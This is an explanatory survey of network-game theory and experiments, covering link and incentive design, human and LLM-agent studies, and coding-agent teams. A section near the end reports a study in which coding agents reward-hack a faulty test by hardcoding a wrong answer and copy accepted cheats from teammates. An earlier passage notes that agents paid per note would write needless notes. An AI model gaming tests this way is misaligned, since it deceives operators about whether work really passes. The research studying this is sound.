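In *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks*, Kor and Zhou (2022) let the planner spend one budget on changing both incentives and links. Links can have any strength up to a cap, and changing a link also has a quadratic cost. If the agents' initial standalone benefits are negligible and no link hits a limit, the best change in the link between i and j is proportional to the product of their eigenvector centralities in the final network. Strengthening a link increases the network's largest eigenvalue in proportion to that product, and when actions are complements, this eigenvalue determines how much the network multiplies incentives. In a later version under the same title, Kor, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that ignoring the initial benefits matters less as the budget grows.

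With a large enough budget, the best network under complements connects everyone at full strength. Completing the network has a limited cost, so the planner spends any remaining money on standalone benefits. Starting from the ring at δ = 0.1, with a cap of 1 on each link, a planner with a very large budget would achieve 31 per cent more welfare by changing both links and benefits than by changing benefits alone.

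Under substitutes, the best network for a large budget splits the agents into two sides of equal size, or as near as possible, and links each agent to everyone on the other side and no one on its own. For four agents this is the ring. Every link helps here, unlike in the earlier result on congestion links, because the planner gives the two sides standalone benefits of opposite sign, and their actions end up with opposite signs too. The link term δx_i x_j is then positive, since δ and x_i x_j are both negative. This could describe trading agents, if x_i is positive for buying and negative for selling, but not agents choosing effort, which is never negative.

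Kor and colleagues also consider a planner who can change only the links. When substitution is weak, this planner should link two agents only if their standalone benefits have opposite signs. If every agent's benefit is positive, there should therefore be no links, which agrees with the earlier result.

Even where the two-sided network applies, it can be hard to find, because choosing who goes on which side is NP-hard when the agents already have links. Small cases can still be checked directly, since eight agents can split into two equal sides in only 35 ways. In the paper's eight-agent simulation, which starts from a star of half-strength links, the best network changes shape abruptly as the budget grows. It has one agent facing seven at a budget of 34, two facing six at 35, three facing five at 43, and four facing four from 59. A planner who expects a larger budget later might therefore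 build links that they would soon want to remove.

Changing incentives and changing links differ most in how they affect inequality. In the star, agent 1 initially earns 1.4 times as much as a leaf. If the company spends a very large budget only on standalone benefits, the ratio approaches 3, because payoffs become proportional to squared centrality. If it can also change the links, it links every pair of agents and payoffs become equal. A moderate budget can instead make payoffs less equal. In a five-agent example from Kor and colleagues, the smallest share of total payoff falls from 18.8 to 16.8 per cent at a budget of 4, before all shares reach 20 per cent at a budget of 8.

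### What the designer has to know

The levers differ in how much information they need:

| Lever | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Free links between agents that help each other | That δ is positive |
| Links with a cost | δ, the standalone benefits and the cost of each link |
| Payments set in advance | δ, G, every standalone benefit, and each agent's effort |
| Payments adjusted by trial | Each agent's effort and its current marginal effect on the others |
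| Difference rewards | Total welfare with and without each agent's work |
| A budget for standalone benefits | δ, G and the expected standalone benefits |

The last row requires expected benefits because Galeotti and colleagues show that a planner who is unsure of the agents' benefits should treat each benefit as equal to its expected value.

A wrong estimate of δ also does more harm when the company sets payments than when it chooses links. Suppose all four agents are connected, the true δ is 0.1, and the company sets payments in advance from its estimate. Total welfare is 4.86 if it believes δ is 0.08 and 4.53 if it believes δ is 0.12, compared with an optimum of 5. If it believes δ is 0.14, the agents work so hard that total welfare falls to −0.74, below the 4.082 they would earn without payments. Connecting them would have been right in all three cases, provided links are free. A company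 that is unsure of δ should therefore start with low payments and raise them as it measures their effects.

A further weakness of payments is that they require a measure of effort, which adding a link does not. This weakness does not show up in the model, where effort is the same thing that helps the neighbours. In a real deployment, the company can pay only for something it can count, such as tokens used or notes written, and an agent that earns 0.75 for each note has a reason to write notes nobody needs. A difference reward is harder to exploit in this way because it depends on what the team achieves, but it is only as good as the company's measure of that achievement.

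## What happens when agents rewire the network, or do not behave as the model assumes?

The designs above assume that links stay as the designer sets them. In practice, a company can open a channel between two agents, but the agents decide how much to use it, and some can open channels of their own.

### Agents that choose their own links

Suppose the company lets its four agents form links themselves. A link needs the consent of both agents, and each pays κ for it. If everyone else's effort stays the same, agent i gains

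δx_i x_j + ½δ²x_j² − κ

from a new link to agent j, because its best reply rises by δx_j and its payoff before link costs is half the square of its best reply. This gain increases with both agents' effort. If agent i wants to keep a link to j, it therefore also wants a link to any agent k that works at least as hard as j, and k will agree for the same reason. Agent k then has all of j's other neighbours, so the network is a nested split graph, the shape a designer would also choose.

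*Peer effects in endogenous networks* (Hiller, 2013) proves this for a general class of payoffs, whether one agent can form a link alone or both must agree. But a nested network can still have a lower total payoff than another stable network. If κ is 0.132, three networks are stable, meaning that no agent gains by dropping links and no two agents both gain by adding one. After link costs, the total payoff is 2.498 when everyone is connected, 2.052 for a triangle that leaves one agent out, and 2 with no links. Agents that start unconnected stay that way, because a first link would gain each of them only 0.105, which is less than the link cost κ. The company can fix this by connecting everyone once, since the agents will then keep their links.

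At higher costs, this no longer works. Hiller shows that, for some range of link costs, every network the agents could settle on is inefficient, and for part of that range it also differs in shape from the efficient one. For the four agents, this happens when a link costs between 0.347 and 0.5 in total. Connecting everyone would then be worthwhile if the company could also dictate effort, but selfish agents will keep no links.

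In *Nestedness in Networks*, König, Tessone and Zenou model agents who choose partners based on centrality and form links that last for random periods. In the long run, this process produces nested split graphs, and the model fits four real-world network datasets well. A company that finds its agents in a nested network therefore can't conclude that the network is a good one.

Agents choose better when links run one way and use up only attention. In *A Network Formation Game for Katz Centrality Maximization* (Balaji R, Wankhede and Tallapragada, 2026), each agent divides a fixed budget of link strength among the others to make itself as central as possible. Katz centrality is Bonacich centrality without the walk of length zero, so in the coding agents' game a more central agent also earns more. Each agent has the same centrality in every equilibrium, and it is the highest the budgets allow.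 All agents reach their highest centrality at once because an agent that finds better sources takes nothing from the others and becomes a better source itself. A company could let its agents choose links of this kind, although they would still work too little.

### Paying for links or for effort

A designer that cannot fix the links may still be able to subsidise them. In the main model of Dasaratha and Shah, agents choose their effort and how much to invest in each link at the same time. The strength of a link, g_ij, is the sum of what its two agents invest. An investment of h costs an agent ½fh², and each unit of link strength is worth s to both agents, apart from any help with their work. If the planner also pays both agents σ per unit of link strength, each invests

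h = (δx_i x_j + s + σ)/f

The planner wants more effort and has a fixed budget. To compare the two subsidies, suppose it raises σ by a small amount ε. The link strengthens by 2ε/f, which raises agent i's return to effort by 2δεx_j/f and agent j's by 2δεx_i/f. The planner could give the agents exactly the same incentives by paying for effort, at a cost of 4δεx_i x_j/f. Doing it through the link costs

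4ε(δx_i x_j + s + 2σ)/f

because the planner pays both agents for the whole link, including the part they would have built anyway. The link subsidy is therefore cheaper only while s + 2σ is negative. If s is zero or more, the planner should not subsidise the link at all. If s is negative, and the planner is paying both of the linked agents for effort, it should also subsidise the link at a rate of |s|/2. The costs of effort and of forming links do not affect this rule.

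Dasaratha and Shah suggest that s is positive for school friendships, which pupils enjoy for their own sake, and negative for research partnerships between firms. It would also be negative for coding agents if reading a colleague's notes uses tokens and has no other use. The company should then pay part of the cost of reading as well as paying for effort.

In the benchmark model, agents form links without considering the game, and each invests (s + σ)/f. The link subsidy is then cheaper whenever δx_i x_j is greater than s + 2σ, which happens when agents work hard. When agents do consider the game, hard work already produces strong links, and the planner would have to pay the subsidy on the full strength of those links.

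### A designed network that backfired

*From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) tested a designed network on first-year students at the US Air Force Academy. The Academy normally assigns these students at random to squadrons of about 30 first-years, who live, eat and study together. In records from six graduating classes, the third of students with the lowest predicted grades did better when more of their squadron had high verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance test.

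For the students who entered in 2007 and 2008, the Academy filled 20 squadrons a year at random and used an algorithm to fill the other 20. The algorithm gave the weakest students as many high-scoring peers as it could. To make room, it moved many of the middle students into squadrons of their own, so the weakest students' squadrons consisted largely of the strongest and the weakest. The table shows how the designed squadrons affected grades, which averaged about 2.8.

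| Students | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Strongest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The loss for the weakest students is borderline significant (p = 0.055), but it is clearly different from the predicted gain. When Carrell and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times using their estimated peer effects, the weakest students showed a loss in only 39 runs. The peer effects had not disappeared either, since estimates from the randomly filled squadrons of the same years were similar to the earlier estimates.

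A later survey asked students whom they had studied with and befriended. In the designed squadrons, the share of weak students among a weak student's study partners was 17.1 percentage points higher than in the random squadrons. If students had chosen partners at random within their squadrons, it would have been only 12.5 points higher. Under random choice, the share of friends with high verbal scores would have been 11.2 points higher, but it was only 0.4 points higher. In the model's terms, the students chose the network G from the links the Academy made possible.

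The survey is weaker evidence than the grades, because only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers, and those students were recalling their first year. Carrell and colleagues also could not rule out that weak students simply need middle students around them. Neither problem showed up in the old records. Some squadrons had ended up lopsided by chance, and by four of five measures of lopsidedness, the weak students in those squadrons had done slightly better than average.

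### How middle students can hold a group together

*Games on Endogenous Networks* (Sadler and Golub, 2021) studies players who choose their links and actions together, and uses the theory to interpret results like the Academy's. A small example shows how such a design can fail. Let x_i be student i's effort. Suppose each partner j adds x_i x_j to i's payoff but also subtracts ½x_i² from it, because working with more people takes time. Student i's best reply is then the average of i's standalone benefit and the partners' efforts.

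In a group of four students with standalone benefits of 4, 6, 6 and 9, everyone wants to work with everyone, and their efforts are 5.8, 6.2, 6.2 and 6.8. If another weak student and another strong one replaced the two middle students, and all four stayed linked, the weak students would work at 6 and the strong ones at 7. A designer who assumed the links would hold would therefore expect the weak students to gain.

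But the group can also split into two pairs, with the weak students working at an effort of 4 and the strong ones at 9. Neither strong student then wants a weak partner, because adding one would lower the strong student's payoff from 81 to 80.7 if the others' efforts stayed the same. The middle students had prevented this split, because they would work with weak students and strong students would work with them.

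The example fits only part of what happened, because it also implies that the strongest students would gain a lot, and they did not. It still suggests that a company that puts agents in a shared channel should log who reads whose notes, and check whether the pattern changes when the company changes the group.

### How people play the game

Even when the links stay fixed, agents may not choose their best replies. In *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games* (Gallo and Yan, 2015), 234 people played the game online for 40 rounds, with new positions in the network each round. Everyone had a standalone benefit of 20 and chose an effort between 0 and 100. The intensity δ was one-sixth in the 21-position network and 0.1 in the others. The table gives some of the results.

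| Network | Position | Links | Predicted effort | Average effort in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of nine | Any | 2 | 25 | 29.3 |
| Wheel of nine | Hub | 8 | 44 | 51.0 |
| Wheel of nine | Rim | 3 | 31 | 34.9 |
| 21 positions | In a dense group | 5 | 77 or 78 | 79 |
| 21 positions | Next to the middle of the bridge | 2 | 38 | 40.8 |
| 21 positions | Middle of the bridge | 2 | 33 | 39.0 |
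| 21 positions | Edge | 1 | 33 | 34.6 |

In the ring, people worked harder than in the selfish equilibrium, with effort about halfway between that equilibrium and the welfare optimum of 33. In the wheel, they also worked harder, but by a smaller margin. In the two larger networks, their effort was close to the equilibrium, which is good evidence for the theory because predicted effort varies so much with position.

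People may have used a shortcut, choosing their effort by how many links they had and not by looking at the whole network. Gallo and Yan conclude this from behaviour in the 21-position network, where a bridge of three positions joins two dense groups. The middle of the bridge has two links, but its neighbours are not very active, so its predicted effort is the same as for an edge position with one link. People in the middle instead worked about as hard as those in the other two-link positions. The shortcut works well in most networks, where link count and predicted effort largely agree.

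Extra effort in the ring did not raise total payoffs above the equilibrium level, because people's choices varied. If everyone had chosen an effort of exactly 29.3, each would have earned about 16 points a round more than in equilibrium. But if choices vary independently, each person loses half the variance of their own effort, or about 29 points at the observed standard deviation of 7.6. A designer with erratic agents can therefore expect lower payoffs than the equilibrium formula gives, even if the agents' average effort matches the equilibrium.

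Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice*, found a larger departure from the theory. Groups of 25 people played with a standalone benefit of 10 and δ of 0.1 or −0.1. For each extra unit of effort that the theory predicted for a more central position, people added 0.65 to 0.88 units. In one network, each of five core members was linked to the other four and to four outer members. With complements (δ = 0.1), the theory predicted an effort of 25 for each core member, but they chose about 21.

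Imitation can explain this. Suppose all five core members work at 25 and one of them cuts back slightly. It loses almost nothing, because 25 was its best reply, but the other four get less help from it. It now has the highest payoff in the core, so the others copy it. In the simplest version of the model, effort stops falling when core members work at 21.2 and outer members at 12.1, which would put total welfare about 10 per cent below the equilibrium level.

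Choi and colleagues showed every player the choices and payoffs of all 25 players, whereas Gallo and Yan showed each player only their own points and their neighbours' efforts. That may be why imitation mattered in the first experiment but not the second, although the experiments also differed in other ways. If so, a dashboard showing everyone's results could lead hubs to work less, even though it should make no difference in the basic game. A company that relies on hubs could test this by hiding the scores from some groups.

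### Influence or similarity

Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to tell whether links cause effort. *Peer Effects and Social Networks in Education* (Calvó-Armengol, Patacchini and Zenou, 2009) applied the model to friendships among American teenagers. Pupils whose Bonacich centrality was one standard deviation higher had school results about 7 per cent of a standard deviation better. This estimate controls for the pupils' measured characteristics and for anything shared by everyone in the same friendship network, but it does not rule out that pupils who would have done well anyway chose each other as friends.

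In the star, the centre's effort is 1.340 and each leaf's is 1.134. These efforts would be the same if links had no effect and the agents' standalone benefits were 1.340 and 1.134. No amount of data on effort in this one network could distinguish the two cases, but adding links would raise welfare only if links have an effect.

Random assignment to squadrons helps because students can't choose their squadron, but they still choose their friends within it. Unlike a school, a company can switch individual links between agents on and off at random and measure how each agent's effort changes.

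### Designs near the feedback limit

Even a careful experiment gives only an estimate of δ, and the harm from a small error depends on how close the design is to the feedback limit. When ten agents with a_i = 1 are all connected, each agent's effort is 1/(1 − 9δ).

| δ | Effort of each agent | Equilibrium welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 6.9 | 238 |
| 0.100 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.105 | 18.2 | 1,653 |
| 0.112 | no equilibrium | – |

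A 5 per cent error in δ can therefore halve or triple the welfare the company should expect. When all agents have the same number of links, a 1 per cent change in δ changes welfare by about 2r/(1 − r) per cent, where r is δρ(G). The change is 18 per cent for these ten agents but less than 1 per cent for the company's original four.

The network becomes fragile in the same way. If one of the 45 links among the ten agents fails at δ = 0.1, welfare falls from 500 to 356. The two agents that lose the link cut their effort, the other eight respond, and the successive rounds of responses shrink slowly.

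Slow feedback also makes short trials misleading. If the ten agents start at an effort of 1 and repeatedly choose best replies, their effort reaches only 6.9 after ten rounds at δ = 0.1, and 8.4 at δ = 0.105. A company that stopped the trial then would miss much of the eventual effort and most of the difference between the two values of δ. The agents need 43 rounds to get within 1 per cent of equilibrium at δ = 0.1, and 81 at δ = 0.105.

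Averaging welfare over the uncertainty in δ makes the problem worse. If δ is equally likely to be 0.095 or 0.105, expected welfare is about 945, nearly double the 500 at δ = 0.1. A designer who maximised this average would move towards the limit, where welfare in the good case looks enormous, and might cross it.

A cap on effort removes most of this sensitivity. If no agent can work above 3, all ten work at 3 for any δ in this range, and welfare is 62, 66 or 70 at δ = 0.095, 0.1 or 0.105. This is far below 500, but the 500 requires effort of ten times the standalone level, which is unrealistic for agents with token budgets. The company should find the effort level at which its agents' budgets bind before it relies on the formula.

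### Working out the network from what agents do

A designer may not know G either. Observing everyone's effort once is not enough, since four agents give four equations and there are twelve possible one-way links. Experiments can fill the gap. If the company raises one agent's standalone benefit slightly and records how much everyone's effort changes, it learns one column of M = (I − δG)⁻¹. After doing this for every agent, it can calculate

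δG = I − M⁻¹

Inverting M removes the indirect effects that travel along walks, such as the effect of one leaf of the star on another, and leaves only the links.

When there are many agents and few observations, the designer has to add assumptions to estimate the network. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Graph Topology with Functional Priors via Bilevel Optimization*, assume that real networks tend to produce high total effort in equilibrium, which they call welfare. The inner problem of their method is to compute the equilibrium on a candidate network, and the outer problem is to adjust the network to fit the data while favouring high welfare. To save time, the algorithm updates the agents' efforts and the network together, taking larger steps for the efforts so that they keep up with the changing network.

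As evidence for the assumption, Zhang and colleagues rewired known networks at random and calculated how much of the extra effort created by links would remain. With half the links rewired, a karate club's friendship network kept 78 per cent and a network of dolphins kept 93 per cent. They take the larger drop in human networks as a sign that these networks are close to the best possible. But random rewiring breaks up hubs, so it lowers total effort in any network with strong hubs, however the network arose. Hubs can form without anyone aiming for high total effort, as they do in the model of König and colleagues.

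The way the method fits social data also suits the coding agents' game poorly, because it favours links between agents whose observed behaviour is similar. In the star, the leaves all behave identically and the centre behaves differently, so this part of the method would favour links between leaves, which do not exist. The preference for high effort would not correct the mistake, because the method fixes the total strength of the links that each agent draws on, and all such networks produce the same total effort if spillovers are linear and standalone benefits are equal. The experiments above are a better choice for a company that can run them, especially if it wants to know whether its network is a good one, because this method assumes that it is.

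### When only the statistics of the network are known

With hundreds of agents, the designer may not need to know the exact links. Parise and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Graphon games*, describe a network by a graphon, a function that gives the probability or strength of a link between any two types of agent. They prove that, in large networks drawn at random from the same graphon, equilibrium behaviour is close to that of a game with infinitely many agents.

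One of their examples has two communities. Suppose 25 agents belong to one team and 75 to another, and two agents have a link with probability 0.8 if they are in the same team and 0.1 if they are not. Let a_i = 1 and δ = 0.008. Replacing each agent's actual neighbours with the average number it should have gives two equations, where s is effort in the small team and l is effort in the large one:

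s = 1 + 0.16s + 0.06l

l = 1 + 0.02s + 0.48l

The solution is 1.33 for the small team and 1.97 for the large one. Because links are drawn at random, an individual member of the large team typically ends up about 0.06 away from 1.97. This error shrinks as the network grows, provided δ falls in proportion so that total spillovers stay the same. In Parise and Ozdaglar's simulation with 250 agents, effort is almost completely predictable from an agent's team.

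A planner who knows only these averages can also choose incentives almost as well as one who knows every link, and with communities like these it can set one payment per team. The agents don't need to know the exact network either, because if they all know the probabilities and play the idealised equilibrium, none can gain much by doing something else.

The method is of little use for four agents, because a random draw of six possible links can produce almost any network. The company also cannot use it to find out which link has failed. Parise and Ozdaglar assume that links form at random rather than by the agents' choice. If the company pays one team more and its members work harder, agents elsewhere have a reason to link to them, and the probabilities the company used to set its payments will no longer be accurate.

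## What have experiments with AI agents found about who is connected to whom?

People who play the network game in a laboratory come fairly close to its predictions. Nobody appears to have published the same test with AI agents on different networks. The most similar experiment keeps the interactions fixed and varies only which agents can see each other's actions.

### Ten agents and an operator who controls what they see

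Ilami and Heydari had ten copies of one small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, play six games of 20 rounds each. By default, an agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round, such as the group's total contribution. After the first round, an operator could add up to 90 one-way observation links, each showing one agent another agent's past actions but not that agent's payoffs. The agents could not send messages, and all ten affected one another throughout, so only the information network changed.

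The experiment had 1,080 episodes, 12 for each combination of game and setting. The table gives average welfare, which is the sum of all payoffs over the 20 rounds, with each round counting 5 per cent less than the one before.

| Game | What each agent chooses | No observation | Full observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A safe option or an unknown, better one | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Sum guessing | A number, so that the group's sum hits a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
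| Stag hunt | A safe reward, or a larger one that needs all ten agents | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | How many of 20 tokens to give to a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Threshold public goods | The same, but the pool pays only above a hidden total | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Go out or stay home, where going pays only if fewer than seven go | 192 | 125 |

Observation tended to help in the first three games, where doing what the others do is usually good for the group, although the trend in the stag hunt could be chance. It hurt in the last three, where each agent is tempted to do something that harms the group. Ilami and Heydari's comparison of the two kinds of game gave a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with three games of each kind. They also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information had room to change welfare, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about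 other games.

The public goods totals are easier to interpret as average gifts. An agent that gives a token loses 1, and each of the ten agents, including the giver, gets back 0.5. Welfare of 9,299 corresponds to an average gift of about 13 tokens, and 5,514 to about 6. Selfish agents that looked only at the current round would give nothing, and ten of them would earn 2,566 in total. So these agents began by giving far more than selfish agents would, and seeing each other moved them towards selfish play. Some of the generosity probably came from a statement in the prompt that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high.

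In the crowded bar, agents did badly with or without links. With full observation, they earned about as much as if they had all stayed home every night (128). Without links they earned 192, less than a quarter of the 821 they could have earned if six had gone out each night.

### Imitation or best replies

Ilami and Heydari estimated how each agent's next action depended on its own last action and on those of the peers it could and could not see. In the public goods game, when visible peers gave one more token, an agent raised its own contribution by 0.38 tokens. The peers it could not see had almost no effect.

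That response is not a best reply to the current round, because keeping every token earns an agent the most whatever the others give. It could be imitation or reciprocity. The sum-guessing game separates copying from best replies more clearly, because an agent that wants the sum to hit a fixed target should guess lower when the others guess higher. The agents instead guessed higher, by 0.49 for each unit increase in the others' guesses.

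The crowded bar is the only game where agents moved away from what visible peers had done, which is consistent with a game that rewards being different. But they moved away much more strongly from what unseen peers had done (−0.46, against −0.10 for visible peers). Every agent knew the total attendance from the summary, so agents may have avoided crowds in general while still leaning towards the peers they could see.

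Ilami and Heydari describe the process with a linear equation. In the notation used so far, with θ for a target towards which the game's feedback pulls everyone, it is

x_i(t+1) = ηθ + (1 − η − κ)x_i(t) + κ Σ_j m_ij x_j(t)

Here η is the strength of the pull, κ is the strength of imitation, and m_ij is the share of agent i's attention that goes to agent j. The shares add up to 1 for each agent. The best-reply process that Golub uses looks similar:

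x_i(t+1) = a_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j(t)

An imitator responds to the average effort of the agents it watches, so watching more agents does not in itself make it work harder, whereas an agent that plays a best reply responds to the sum of their efforts. Imitators all end up at θ, whatever the network, while the efforts of best-replying agents depend on their positions in it. The payoffs determine δ, but κ is a habit of the agent, so an imitator copies its neighbours even when their work does not benefit its own.

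The imitation equation also fails to explain the experiment's main result, a 41 per cent fall in welfare under full observation. When everyone watches everyone else equally, the effects of copying cancel out in the average gift, which follows the same path as it would with no links. Welfare in the public goods game depends only on total gifts, so the equation predicts no change in welfare.

One possible explanation is that agents copy low gifts more readily than high ones. If one agent gives 8 and another gives 16, and only the second moves halfway towards the first, the average gift falls from 12 to 10. Researchers could test this with the experiment's logs by estimating separately how agents respond to more generous and less generous peers.

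### Forty links in four layouts

In a second set of runs, the operator always arranged 40 links in one of four layouts: a few hubs with most of the links, links that mixed the whole group well, the same number of links for every agent, or two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. Layout made little difference in the games where observation helps. The table shows results for the other three games, alongside the results with no links.

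| Game | No links | Hubs | Well mixed | Equal numbers | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 9,299 | 8,870 | 8,032 | 8,761 | 6,189 |
| Threshold public goods | 3,628 | 3,567 | 3,425 | 3,135 | 3,110 |
| Crowded bar | 192 | 163 | 151 | 124 | 110 |

The two-cluster layout did worst in all three games, with welfare 13 to 33 per cent below that of the best layout. Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settles into the harmful behaviour on its own, because little information reaches it from the rest of the group to correct that behaviour.

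The numbers support this well for public goods but poorly for the other two games. In those games, the layout that gives every agent the same number of links did almost as badly as the clusters, and the small differences could be due to chance. Yet by Ilami and Heydari's own measure, behaviour spreads faster through that layout than through any of the others. Like the clusters, it has no hubs. In the threshold game, 40 links placed at random gave 3,057, lower than the clusters' result. The experiment compares only four layouts, which differ in several ways at once, so it cannot show which feature matters, as Ilami and Heydari acknowledge.

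In all three games, having no links worked better than even the best layout. An operator of agents like these should therefore decide whether to show them each other's actions before choosing a layout.

### Other agents use what they see differently

A larger model with different instructions can turn the same visibility to good use. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied Google's Gemini Pro in two games. In one, a Cournot game, each agent chooses a quantity x_i and its return per unit falls as the total rises. Its payoff is b_i x_i − x_i Σ_j x_j, where the sum includes agent i itself. Halving every payoff leaves behaviour the same and gives

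u_i = ½b_i x_i − ½x_i² − ½ Σ_{j≠i} x_i x_j

This is a linear-quadratic network game with a_i = ½b_i, δ = −½ and every agent linked to every other. With two agents and a_i = 1, each should choose 0.667 if both are selfish and 0.5 if they want the highest total payoff.

Yao and colleagues report that agents' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. Agents told to maximise only the current round's payoff played best replies and settled at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their actions very slowly. When the prompt did not state the number of rounds, behaviour became unstable and differed between models.

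In the second game, where agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, a longer prompt included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone and advice to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. Two agents with this prompt reached the welfare optimum. Larger groups came close only when each agent could see every other agent's bid, and cooperation failed when agents saw just the total.

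So visibility helped in a game where private and collective interests conflict, the opposite of what happened with the small Qwen agents. Agents that plan to reciprocate need to see who cooperated, but the same information may show agents without such a plan that others are giving less. The longer prompt nearly told agents to cooperate, so their cooperation under it is weak evidence of what they would do without that prompt.

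Yao and colleagues summarise the agents' reasoning as a payoff that gives some weight to the other agents' payoffs. The fitted weight is close to zero when an agent cannot see individual actions. It also falls as the last round approaches and drops sharply after another agent stops cooperating. If this is right, an observation link can partly substitute for an incentive. The basic game rules this out because it holds each agent's objective fixed.

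Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, also found that agents cooperated more when they had more information. Fifty agents, running on a small Llama model, played a prisoner's dilemma with each of their neighbours. In this game both players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Each agent's prompt gave it one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and stated how many of its neighbours had cooperated in the last round. When the prompt left out the number of cooperating neighbours, cooperation fell from about 45 to 25 per cent.

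Over 20 rounds, agents on a network where everyone had four neighbours cooperated 47.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 45.6 per cent on a network of local neighbourhoods with a few long-distance shortcuts, 36.7 per cent with many shortcuts, and 42.0 per cent on a network with hubs. Qiu argues that tightly clustered neighbourhoods protect cooperators and that shortcuts let defectors in. But the paper's own description of the networks contradicts this, because the most cooperative network had the least clustering of the four (0.090, compared with 0.343 for the one with few shortcuts) and its agents were fewer steps apart on average.

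Who occupied the hubs made a larger difference. Qiu gave the five best-connected agents one personality and assigned the others at random. Cooperation was 67.5 per cent when those five were sociable, 28.0 per cent when they were commanding, and 43.8 per cent when their personalities were random too. Agents at hubs play many of the games counted in these averages, so some of the gap is just their own behaviour. A designer who can place agents should still put the most cooperative in the best-connected positions.

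A simulation that matches a group average may still get individuals wrong. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares nine open models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on a network. The selected model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off, but it matched finer levels of behaviour less consistently.

Some departures from equilibrium may come from poor forecasts, even in games where everyone benefits from more participation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, asked 50 GPT-5 agents to predict how many of them would join an activity. Each agent that joined made joining more attractive to all the others. The agents predicted too few participants when the price was low and too many when it was high. Showing them past rounds helped if participation had moved steadily in one direction, but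 not if it had jumped around.

The same error in the coding agents' game would shrink the differences in effort between positions. Agents next to a busy hub would underestimate how much it works and so work too little, while agents with idle neighbours would work too much. People in the experiment by Choi and colleagues deviated in the same direction, adding less effort in central positions than the theory predicts.

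### When a link carries cheating

Agents that reuse each other's code can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

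In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work. Most ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. The instructions for teams also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this alone led many agents to cheat. Adding one accepted cheat to the team's shared record then raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent, and from 17 to 58 per cent for the related model GPT-5.6 Terra.

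Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. For an agent that behaves this way, the choice of links has no effect on this kind of cheating. But the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. Vaid cites an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Rejecting cheats gave limited protection when other agents could still read them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows other agents code that passes the test. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. An operator could delete them without closing the channel.

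The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether it had been accepted. One agent, controlled by Vaid, cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents said nothing, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

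The planted agent did not start all of the cheating. About 21 of the 191 other agents in each network (11 per cent) cheated in the first round, but only six could see the planted agent cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test may explain the rest. In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents who saw six honest teammates fail it cheated, while none did when the record was empty. Shutting down the planted agent, as one might after a search for a key player, would therefore have left other sources of cheating in place.

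Cheating reached 26 per cent of agents when neighbours were mostly linked to each other and 34 per cent when Vaid shuffled the links at random. The experiment had little power to detect such a difference, because there were only 12 networks and agents in the same network influence each other. If the difference is real, it fits a behaviour that starts in a few places and spreads from there, since a cheater in a tight neighbourhood keeps exposing the same few agents. In Ilami and Heydari's games every agent faced the temptation from the start, so clustering could not limit how many were exposed to it.

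Agents can also pass corrections along their links. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating after three rounds was 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat after a warning, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted. How far cheating spreads also depends on the task. On the second network problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

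Cheating here is an on/off choice, so the linear-quadratic formulas do not apply directly. But when a company connects its coding agents to share useful work, they might also copy other behavior from each other, including cheating, so the company needs to subtract the expected harm from the value of each link.

### Teams with one shared score

Much of the research on who AI agents should talk to concerns teams whose members all work for the same score. In *Agent Q-Mix*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) let three agents choose how to communicate in each round. An agent can work alone, broadcast to everyone, query one other agent, collect everyone's answers, pass its work on for checking, or debate with a partner. Their choices form that round's network. After two or three rounds, a final step combines their work into one answer, and the team's reward is its accuracy minus a penalty for the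 tokens it uses.

The system learns through QMIX. Each agent has a small neural network that estimates the value of its six options, separate from the language model that does the task. During training, another network combines the agents' estimates into a prediction of the team's reward. That prediction never falls when one agent's estimate rises, so if each agent picks its own highest-valued option, the team gets the combination with the highest predicted reward. The agents can therefore choose separately after training.

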